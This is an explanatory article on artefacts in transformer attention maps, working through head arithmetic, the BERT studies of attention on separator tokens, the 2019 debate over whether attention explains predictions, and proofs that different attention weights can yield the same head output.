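# Artefacts in transformer attention maps and the methods that correct them

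## How an attention map is produced and what it is read for

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often a text, as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models are based on it.

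Attention lets information pass between tokens. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads, and each head updates a token by adding a weighted average of information from the whole sequence. An attention weight is the share of that average, between 0 and 1, that one token gives to another, and the weights each token gives sum to 1. Raw attention, written A, is the table of these weights, with a row for each token that gives weight and a column for each token that receives it. Plotting the table as a heatmap, for one head in one layer, produces an attention map. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as the simplest way to visualise attention, and tools such as BertViz draw interactive versions.

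Attention maps require no extra computation and look easy to read. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention might make models more interpretable. But a map can mislead, because large weights may fall on separators and punctuation marks that carry little content, and part of the map may have no effect on the output. A correction called effective attention removes that part. Understanding how either problem can happen requires knowing how a head computes its weights and what it does with them.

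### One sentence through one head

This example follows the token "chase" through a single head for the sentence "dogs chase cats", with one token per word. The numbers are invented and far smaller than real ones.

The head starts from the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at this layer. Stacked as rows, they form a d_s × d matrix E, where d_s is the number of tokens and d is the length of each embedding. Here d_s = 3 and d = 3, and the embeddings are (1, 0, 0) for "dogs", (0, 1, 0) for "chase" and (0, 0, 1) for "cats". The head multiplies E by three matrices learned in training, W^Q, W^K and W^V, to produce Q, K and V. The rows of these matrices are the tokens' query, key and value vectors, respectively. Queries and keys have the same length, d_k, because the next step compares them. Value vectors have length d_v.

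Suppose d_k = 4, the query of "chase" is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys are (1, 0, 1, 1) for "dogs", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "chase" and (1, 0, 0, 2) for "cats". The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives 4, 0 and 2. It then divides these by √d_k, which is 2, to get the scores 2, 0 and 1. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, and very large scores would make the next function's gradients too small to learn from.

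That function is the softmax. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For "chase" this means 7.39, 1 and 2.72, with a total of 11.11, so the weights are 0.67 on "dogs", 0.09 on "chase" itself and 0.24 on "cats". These three numbers are one row of the map. The other two tokens have their own queries and therefore their own rows, and for all tokens at once the formula reads

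A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k).

Let the value vectors have length d_v = 2, with (1, 0) for "dogs", (0, 2) for "chase" and (1, 1) for "cats". The weighted sum is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.42). A last matrix, the head matrix H, turns this vector back into one of length d. If the rows of H are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the head's output for "chase" is (0.91, 0.42, 1.33). The layer adds this vector, together with the outputs of its other heads, to the embedding of "chase".

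The original paper instead describes the last step as concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix, W^O. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits that matrix into one block per head and shows that the two descriptions are equivalent. H is one such block, so each head has its own output that one can study separately.

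The sizes in the example compare as follows with those of BERT-base, a Google language model used in much of the research on attention maps.

| Symbol | Meaning | "dogs chase cats" | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| d_s | number of tokens | 3 | up to 512 |
| d | length of an embedding | 3 | 768 |
| d_k | length of a query or key vector | 4 | 64 |
| d_v | length of a value vector | 2 | 64 |

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so a single text yields 144 maps.

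### The matrix T

The head above averaged the value vectors first and applied H afterwards. Matrix multiplication allows the reverse grouping, and Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, use it to define

T = E W^V H, so that the head's output is A E W^V H = A T.

Row j of T is what token j would add to the head's output if its attention weight were 1. In the example, the rows are (1, 0, 1) for "dogs", (0, 2, 2) for "chase" and (1, 1, 2) for "cats". Their sum, weighted by 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, is (0.91, 0.42, 1.33), the same as before. McCormick (2025) considers applying the output matrix before the weighting clearer than the order programs use, because the matrix belongs with the value vectors.

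Some implementations also add a constant bias vector to every value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) includes this bias in the transformed vectors whose weighted sum is the head's output, while T as defined here leaves it out. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the bias shifts the output by the same amount whatever the weights are.

The two factors in the output A T come from different parts of the head. Queries and keys determine A, and values and the head matrix determine T. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) likewise splits a head into two phases, the calculation of the weights and the calculation of the weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment: run a model once and store all its attention weights,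 then run it again with those weights held fixed. In their simplified transformers, which have only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. They also observe that a row of T does not depend on which token attends to it, so two tokens that give "dogs" the same weight receive the same vector from it.

An attention map is a plot of A alone. Nothing about T appears in it.

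### Selection, transmission, importance

People use attention maps to answer various questions, only some of which can be answered from a single weight. It helps to distinguish three claims.

Selection is the claim that the query matched the key. This reading is the closest to what a weight is, and linguistic studies often rely on it. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a head that attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog" is taken to capture the relation between a kind and its category. However, the softmax compares scores only with one another, so the scores 2, 0 and 1 produce exactly the same weights as −8, −10 and −9. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that "dogs" matched better than the alternatives, but not necessarily that it matched well, because the weights must sum to 1 even if no key matches well.

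Transmission is the claim that the token's content reached the head's output. Whether it did depends on T as much as on A. A token whose row of T is close to zero adds almost nothing, even at a weight of 0.9. Kobayashi and colleagues trace the error in weight-only analyses to the assumption that a larger weight means a larger contribution. The direction of the rows matters too, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel at equal weights although neither is close to zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore treats the attention weight as a measure of "selection strength" and counts the length and direction of the vectors separately.

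In the first layer, the content of the token "dogs" is the word itself and its position. In higher layers, it also includes other words that earlier layers have mixed in. Brunner and colleagues point out that many visualisations draw lines between words when the weights connect these mixtures. Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, tries to follow the mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out T in every layer.

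Importance is the claim that the token mattered for the model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) measured it in two ways, mainly in recurrent networks (an older design that reads a text in order). The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the input word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted and the model is run again. The attention map shows neither quantity. The prediction also depends on the other heads, the later layers and a direct path that carries each token's own vector past the head, and another head may do the same job. The content a head passes on may not help either. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) points out that a passage that resembles a question need not support its answer.

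In practice, researchers typically take an attention weight as the importance of one token to another, according to *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics application. *Thought Anchors* (2025) averages weights over pairs of sentences in a model's written reasoning and treats sentences that receive much attention from later ones as candidates for the steps that matter, but warns that the weights need not imply causal links. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) holds that raw weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance, so one has to remove a component and see what changes. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argue that how much this counts against attention as an explanation depends partly on how explanation is defined, since weights may offer one explanation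 of a prediction without being the only possible one.

An artefact is a feature of the map that misleads readers about selection, transmission or importance. The same feature can be accurate about one of these and misleading about another. For example, a dark column over a punctuation mark may correctly show that many queries matched its key, but give a false impression of how much content came from it.

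### Weights that cancel

Some artefacts of transmission have an exact description in linear algebra, and it takes three ideas: rank, left null space and orthogonal projection.

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a mixture of the remaining rows, until there are no such rows. In the example, the row of T for "cats", (1, 1, 2), equals the row for "dogs" plus half the row for "chase". Removing it leaves two rows, neither a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. The rank could not be higher because every row passed through a value vector with only two entries.

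In a mixture of this kind, the tokens' contributions can cancel. If "dogs" has a weight of 1, "chase" 0.5 and "cats" −1, the head's output is zero. The left null space of T is the set of all token weights that T turns into zero ("left" because the weights stand to the left of T in the product). Here it consists of the multiples of (1, 0.5, −1). In general it has d_s − rank(T) independent directions, in this case 3 − 2 = 1.

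Adding a vector from the left null space to a row of A leaves the output unchanged. For example, adding 0.2 × (1, 0.5, −1) to the row (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) gives (0.87, 0.19, 0.04), and the output is still (0.91, 0.42, 1.33). But the new row sums to 1.10, so a softmax could not have produced it.

Two different rows of valid attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose two tokens both have the value vector (3, 1). Weights of (0.9, 0.1) give 0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (3, 1) = (3, 1), and weights of (0.5, 0.5) also give (3, 1), yet one map shows a strong preference for the first token and the other shows none. The difference between the rows, (0.4, −0.4), adds and subtracts 0.4 of the same vector. Since H turns identical value vectors into identical rows of T, this difference lies in the left null space of T, which here contains all multiples of (1, −1). The attention weights are therefore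 not identifiable, meaning that they cannot be worked out uniquely from the head's output.

Orthogonal projection onto the left null space finds the part of a row that cancels in the output. Here the row is the point (0.9, 0.1), and the left null space is the line through the origin and (1, −1). A perpendicular from the point to the line meets it at the projection, the point of the null space nearest to the row. The dot product of (0.9, 0.1) with (1, −1) is 0.8. Dividing by the squared length of (1, −1), which is 2, gives 0.4, so the projection is 0.4 × (1, −1) = (0.4, −0.4). Subtracting it from the row leaves (0.5, 0.5). The rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) leave the same remainder, as does every other row with the same output.

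Whether the remainder should replace the original weights depends on what the map is read for. If the first token's key matched better, 0.9 is still the correct record of selection. For importance, deleting the first token would move all the weight to the second and leave the head's output at (3, 1), so by the leave-one-out test, and looking at this head only, the first token did not matter. Transmission is harder to judge. The head multiplied the first token's vector by 0.9, so one can argue that nine tenths of the output came from that token. One can also argue that the two tokens are interchangeable, because the output passed to the rest of the network is the same whichever of them supplied it. The algebra does not determine which notion of transmission to use.

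### Encoders and decoders

The calculation so far let "chase" give weight to "cats", a word that comes after it. Encoders such as BERT allow this, since they process a whole text at once and every token can draw on every other. Decoders such as the GPT models generate text from left to right, and in training they must not have access to the token they have to predict. They therefore apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. With the mask, the row for "chase" becomes 0.88 on "dogs", 0.12 on "chase" and 0 on "cats", and the row for "dogs" has all its weight on "dogs".

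The causal mask leaves a decoder's map empty above the diagonal. The i-th token's row therefore involves only the first i rows of T, so the weights have fewer ways to cancel for early tokens. Column totals also need adjusting, because every row can give weight to the first token but only the last row can give weight to the last token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone average a token's score only over the positions from that token onwards, and *Thought Anchors* averages each column only below the diagonal. Without such an adjustment, the first column looks heavy partly because of the mask.

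## 2019: attention piled on separators, punctuation and neighbouring tokens

In 2019, several research groups searched BERT's attention maps for signs that the model had learned grammar. They found some, but much of the attention weight was on tokens that have little to do with grammar or meaning.

These included delimiter tokens, which BERT adds to the text and which stand for no word. [CLS] opens every input and [SEP] closes each text within it. In pre-training, BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English to predict hidden words and to classify whether one passage followed another in the source. Users then fine-tune the model by training it further on their own task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

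### Where BERT's weight went

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran the pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments and extracted the attention maps of all 144 heads. Each segment had at most 128 tokens and consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, so it contained one [CLS] and two [SEP] tokens. If the heads had spread their attention evenly over 128 tokens, the two [SEP] tokens would have received about 1.6% of it. In layers 6 to 10, they received over half of the attention.

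Heads in the early layers often favoured [CLS] instead, and heads in the deepest layers favoured periods and commas. Clark and colleagues' head-by-head plots show that these few kinds of token often received more than half of a head's attention. They suggest this may be because [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and pre-training never masks them, while periods and commas are the most common other tokens in the training data apart from "the". A second version of BERT, trained on lower-cased text, showed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

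Neighbouring tokens also drew a lot of weight. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their weight on average to the previous token, and five heads, all in the first six layers, gave more than half to the next one. The pattern persists in newer models, although averaging over all heads makes it look weaker. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in the decoder Mistral-7B, the previous token receives 8.1% of the attention that remains after excluding attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share whatever their content.

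Other heads tracked grammar. Clark and colleagues treated the word with the highest weight as a head's prediction of the current word's grammatical partner, and checked these predictions against annotated newspaper sentences. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Another head in layer 8 linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the next word. No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best reached 34.5%, not far above the 26.3% for always choosing the next word. These results are evidence about selection because they concern which keys matched which queries.

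### The no-op hypothesis

The head that links objects to verbs mostly attended to [SEP] when the current word was not an object. From such examples, Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when its function does not apply. If attending to [SEP] produces an output close to zero, the token's own vector stays almost unchanged.

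They also found evidence against a rival explanation, in which [SEP] collects information about its passage for other heads to read. If that were true, [SEP] should attend broadly over the passage, but it gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

In their main test, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient for each attention weight, which measures how strongly BERT's loss (its error in predicting the hidden words) responds to a small change in that weight. Starting in layer 5, attention to [SEP] becomes high and the gradients for it become very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's outputs.

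The algebra of the head helps to show how far this conclusion reaches. Leaving biases aside, let t_j be row j of T, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token i. Then

gradient for the weight that token i gives to token j = g_i · t_j.

This number is small both when the row for [SEP] is short and when it is long but points in a direction that barely affects the loss, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

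The gradient also measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, which is impossible in a softmax. Suppose a head gives 0.9 to [SEP], whose row of T is (0, 0), and 0.1 to "chase", whose row is (4, 2). The output is (0.4, 0.2). The gradient for the [SEP] weight is zero, because adding more of (0, 0) changes nothing. But if a real head raised the [SEP] weight to 0.95, the weight on "chase" would fall to 0.05 and the output would halve. Without [SEP] in the input, all the weight would go to "chase" and the output would be (4, 2), ten times as long. So the small gradients support the claim that little useful content came from [SEP], but the weight on [SEP] could still have a function. Under the no-op hypothesis, it keeps other content out.

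*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites Clark and colleagues among its sources for the same hypothesis about first-token sinks in large language models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites direct measurements in which BERT's [SEP] has value outputs near zero despite receiving high attention.

### Five kinds of map

Clark and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning changes the attention maps. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding, and found the same five patterns recurring in the resulting maps.

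| Pattern | Where the weight goes | What Kovaleva and colleagues took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | mainly [CLS] and [SEP] | a product of pre-training, important for reasoning across sentences |
| Diagonal | the previous or next token | a product of pre-training |
| Vertical + diagonal | both of the above | a product of pre-training |
| Block | tokens in the same sentence, when the input has two | possibly meaning or grammar |
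| Heterogeneous | varies with the input, with no distinct structure | the likeliest place for interpretable linguistic features |

To estimate how common each pattern is, Kovaleva and colleagues labelled around 400 maps by hand, 30% of them vertical. They trained a convolutional network, a type of model common in image recognition, to assign the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They ran the classifier on up to 1,000 examples per task, and the share of maps it put in the heterogeneous class ranged from 32% for MRPC, a paraphrase task, to 61% for QQP, which pairs up questions. They treat these figures as upper bounds on the share of heads that could carry linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. This caution is justified because the heterogeneous class contains whatever fits none of the other four,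 including maps with no structure.

They had expected some of the vertical stripes to fall on words that matter for the task, so they added up the weight that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words received in each head and compared it with the weight on the delimiters. The stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP]. In every task, the earlier layers attended more to [CLS] and the later ones to [SEP], much as in the maps of Clark and colleagues. Fine-tuning raised the attention to negation words in some heads for one task, and to nouns and direct objects for others, but these weights remained negligible compared with those on the delimiters.

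A head with a diagonal map, which always attends to the neighbouring token, can look as if it has learned syntax, because related words often stand next to each other in English. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates they found had diagonal maps. The comparison with fixed positions in *What Does BERT Look At?* guards against this mistake.

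The classifier uses only images of the attention maps, so it can show where attention goes but not what effect a pattern has. To test whether individual heads matter, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them one at a time by giving every token the same weight, 1/L in a text of L tokens. Disabling some heads improved the results in all seven tasks. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, by 3.2 points, but this gain is the least reliable because RTE is the smallest of the seven datasets.

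An attention head can detect a real relation between words without being necessary for a fine-tuned model's accuracy. On 473 annotated sentences, two of the 144 heads gave unusually high weight to pairs of words linked by meaning, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Yet disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

The two BERT studies disagree about the vertical stripes. Kovaleva and colleagues assumed that attention to delimiters helps the model reason across sentences, while Clark and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest that attention to [SEP] contributes little. The disabling experiment does not settle this, because setting a head's weights equal removes its whole pattern at once. It also raises a question about the no-op hypothesis, because equal weights make a head that was doing nothing add an average of the entire text to every token,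 yet this often did little harm to performance.

### Do the weights explain a prediction?

During the work on BERT, researchers also disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions, mostly in recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model made its prediction from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

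Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, attention's average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 with the gradient measure and between 0.05 and 0.44 with leave-one-out. The two importance measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the low agreement came from the BiLSTM's hidden states, each of which can carry information from every word in the text, while the map shows its weight over a single word.

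They then overwrote the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one experiment they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found that the median change in the prediction was often small, even where one word had originally held most of the weight. In the other they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Many texts had adversarial weights near the maximum. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

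One exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights did alter the prediction for patients with the condition, presumably because such cases depend on a few telling words. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that the attention module itself might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

Both experiments provide evidence about importance, because they test whether the prediction depends on where the weight lies. They provide little evidence about selection, because the experimenters chose the new weights rather than computing them from the query and key vectors. They also do not isolate transmission, because Jain and Wallace compared predictions rather than the averages the attention layer produced.

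Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether a weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it applies to, whatever words went into that state. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The rescaling keeps the weighted average from shrinking towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten classes.

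Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in models that attend over sentences, between 84.2% and 89.6% of decisions stayed the same after either removal. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because such a model typically attends to ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that several sentences may each contain enough evidence for the decision.

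Next they removed weights in order until the decision flipped. If attention ranks importance well, starting from the highest weight should flip the decision after few removals. This order often beat a random one but lost to an order based on gradients. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the test texts. In models without an encoder, where no information had moved between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about hidden states. If an encoder has spread the evidence over the whole text, many hidden states can be interchangeable, and it matters less which one gets the weight.

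### The reply, and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out but objected to the adversarial weights. In a trained model, the attention weights come from parameters that developed together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, so the search could adjust about 179 numbers to preserve a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that it was unsurprising for the search to succeed under those conditions.

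They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by keeping all the weights equal throughout training. This barely lowered F1 on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other), so altered weights on those datasets prove little. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points. The weights stayed surprisingly stable on sentences from film reviews (SST), but those for patients without diabetes varied a good deal from run to run, which made the adversarial differences there less impressive.

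They then trained their own adversary, a complete model for each dataset that had to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. This was harder than adjusting each text separately, but on all four remaining datasets the adversary performed about as well as the original, with an average divergence in attention between 0.405 and 0.514. Jain and Wallace's central finding therefore held in a weaker form.

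Wiegreffe and Pinter's last step was a diagnostic test in which they trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. Weights that mark informative words should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores with different weights.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
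| learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped more than those the simple network learned on its own. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights did worse than uniform weights, although the adversaries themselves still scored 0.815 and 0.905. The diabetes result is less clear because the adversary's own score had already dropped to 0.690 at this setting. On anemia, the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones and were closer to them than on the other datasets.

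This test mainly concerns selection, and it shows that the trained attention module tended to pick words that carry evidence about the right answer. The importance of those words to the BiLSTM's own prediction is less certain, because adversarial models with quite different attention weights reached nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution to anyone looking for a single true explanation of a prediction in its attention weights.

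Both sides argued mainly from experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes, and those experiments covered a narrow range of models. Serrano and Smith warned that transformers' multi-head self-attention might behave differently. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about later generative language models, since the 2019 studies dealt largely with classification.

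### Large weights, small effects

None of this work explained how so much attention weight could have no apparent effect. The experiments measured changes in a loss, a prediction or a task score, all of which are computed after the attention layer. When changing the weights does not change the prediction, these measurements cannot show whether the attention layer's output also stayed the same or changed in a way that had no effect on the later parts of the network.

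A vertical stripe over [SEP] is just as ambiguous. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that in image models, such a stripe can mark either an empty destination or a token that broadcasts useful content to all the others, and that the weights alone do not show which. Telling them apart requires the value vectors, which the 2020 null-space account of the [SEP] peak included through the matrix T.

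## 2019 to 2021: the proof that different attention weights can give the same output, and the objection to it

The experiments on recurrent networks compared predictions, while Brunner and colleagues studied the output of a single attention head. In 2019 they proved that infinitely many sets of attention weights can give the same output when a text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues objected that the proof includes weights that the head may be unable to compute.

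The concept of identifiability comes from statistics, and Brunner and colleagues illustrate it with the linear model y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂. If the only observation is y = 10 with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, then the coefficients (β₁, β₂) could be (10, 0), (4, 3) or (0, 5), among others, because one equation has two unknowns. In an attention head, the unknowns are the weights in one row of the map, one per token, and each entry of the output vector gives one equation. In BERT-base that vector has 768 entries, but the head calculates all of them from 64 numbers, so at most 64 of the equations are independent.

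Statisticians usually ask this question about a model's parameters, which training fixes, whereas a head computes new attention weights for every text. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) studies the parameters. Multiplying W^Q by an invertible matrix and W^K by the matching inverse leaves every score unchanged, so different parameters can produce the same attention map. Morrow finds that this redundancy affects half of the query and key parameters in a single full-size head and 1/(2H) of them with H heads, or about 4% for the 12 heads in a BERT-base layer. The proof by Brunner and colleagues is about the next step, where different maps produce the same output.

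### More tokens than value entries

The proof starts from the matrix T = E W^V H. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors, and the rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows or columns. E has size d_s × d, W^V has size d × d_v and H has size d_v × d. Since d_v is smaller than d,

rank(T) ≤ min(d_s, d_v).

The left null space of T has dimension d_s − rank(T), which is at least d_s − d_v when the text has more than d_v tokens. Adding any vector x from this space to a row a of attention weights leaves the head's output unchanged, so the network makes the same prediction.

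The dimension is exactly d_s − d_v if E, W^V and H have full rank and multiplying them doesn't reduce the rank further. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this on a small transformer they had trained to classify IMDB film reviews. They clipped 100 reviews to each length they tested. For the first head, they computed T's numerical rank, which counts only directions above a small rounding threshold. The rank equalled the number of tokens up to 64 and stayed at 64 for longer texts, as the formula predicts.

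This step alone does not prove that attention weights are unidentifiable, because the softmax may be unable to produce the new row. The altered row for "chase", for example, summed to 1.10, but a softmax row must sum to 1.

### Keeping the weights valid

To keep the sum at 1, the entries of x must add up to 0. Brunner and colleagues impose this requirement by appending a column of ones to T to form the matrix [T, 1]. Multiplying x by this matrix gives xT followed by the sum of the entries of x, so x lies in the left null space of [T, 1] exactly when adding it to the weights changes neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights. The extra column raises the rank by at most 1, so this null space has dimension at least d_s − d_v − 1 and contains nonzero vectors whenever d_s > d_v + 1.

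*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) states this condition as a separate proposition. The printed proof has a maximum where it should have a minimum, which would make the bound vacuous, but the result follows directly because [T, 1] has rank at most d_v + 1. Fixing the sum also keeps the bias vectors, which T omits, from affecting the result.

In "dogs chase cats", d_v is 2 and [T, 1] has rank 3, so with the sum fixed the weights are unique. They are no longer unique in "dogs chase cats daily" if "daily" has the value vector (0, 1), which gives it the row (0, 1, 1) in T. The rows for "dogs" and "chase" add up to (1, 2, 3), and so do the rows for "cats" and "daily". Lowering both weights in one pair and raising both in the other by the same amount therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. Equivalently, (1, 1, −1, −1) lies in the left null space of [T, 1].

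The remaining requirement is that no weight may be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them there. For a direction x, Brunner and colleagues calculate the longest permitted step as

λ_max = the smallest value of a_i / |x_i| among the tokens for which x_i is negative.

Suppose a row for the four-token text is (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). Along (1, 1, −1, −1), the weights of "cats" and "daily" fall, and "daily" reaches zero after a step of 0.1, which gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). In the opposite direction, "chase" reaches zero after the same distance, which gives (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.2). With the value vectors of the example, the weighted sum is (0.8, 0.6) for all three rows and for every row in between. At one end "dogs" has three times the weight of "cats", and at the other end the two are equal. (A softmax cannot reach the ends exactly, because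 it never gives a weight of zero, but it can come as close as one likes.)

For a BERT head with d_v = 64, the bounds are as follows.

| Tokens in the text | Minimum dimension of the null space of T | With row sums fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 64 | 63 |
| 512 | 448 | 447 |

These figures apply to a single row of the map, and each row can vary separately. If the only constraint is that each row keeps the same sum, the weights in a map of 128 tokens can vary in 128 × 127 = 16,256 independent directions. At least 8,064 of these, about half, leave the output unchanged. With 512 tokens, the share is 87%.

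The zeros for 60 tokens mean only that the length of the text does not force alternative weights to exist. The weights may still not be unique, because weight can move between two tokens with identical value vectors without changing the output, however short the text is. In a decoder, the i-th row covers only the first i tokens, so if d_v is 64, length forces alternatives from the 66th token onwards.

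### How far apart the alternatives can be

Even when there are infinitely many alternatives, they may all be nearly identical. If the row in the four-token example were (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), each weight could change by at most 0.01 before another reached zero, so every permitted row would have almost all its weight on "dogs".

Brunner and colleagues identify one-hot rows, in which one token has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, as an exception to their proof. Only that token's weight can fall, so an alternative requires a null-space vector with exactly one negative entry. Nonzero multiples of (1, 1, −1, −1) have two negative entries, so the row (1, 0, 0, 0) has no alternative. In general, a one-hot row has an alternative only if the chosen token's row of T is a weighted average of the other tokens' rows.

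Trained heads often produce rows that are nearly one-hot, although a softmax cannot make them exactly one-hot except through rounding. In *On the Expressive Flexibility of Self-Attention Matrices*, Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2023) plot maps from randomly chosen heads of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, in which most weights tend to be close to zero. Where a row is this concentrated, the proof may permit only changes too small to see on a heatmap.

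When a row spreads its attention evenly, its weights can change far more without changing the output. Carathéodory's theorem implies that any weighted average of vectors with 64 entries is also a weighted average of at most 65 of those vectors. If a BERT head spread its attention evenly over 512 tokens, one could choose 65 of them and redistribute all the weight among these without changing the output. The other 447 tokens, which originally held 87% of the weight, would then have zero weight.

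### The limit on the scores

The proof uses only T, so it treats a row of attention weights as if it could be chosen freely. But a head calculates its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore add to the definition of unidentifiable attention the condition that the head could have produced the alternative weights by comparing queries with keys.

The condition matters because the scores QKᵀ / √d_k form a d_s × d_s matrix whose rank is at most d_k, the length of a key. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) had already examined this limit to find out which attention maps a head can express. It proved that if the keys have at least as many entries as the text has tokens, and the tokens' embeddings are linearly independent, then for every map of positive weights, some W^Q and W^K produce it. With shorter keys, no such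 matrices exist for some texts and maps. BERT processes up to 512 tokens with keys of length 64, so its keys can be much shorter than the text.

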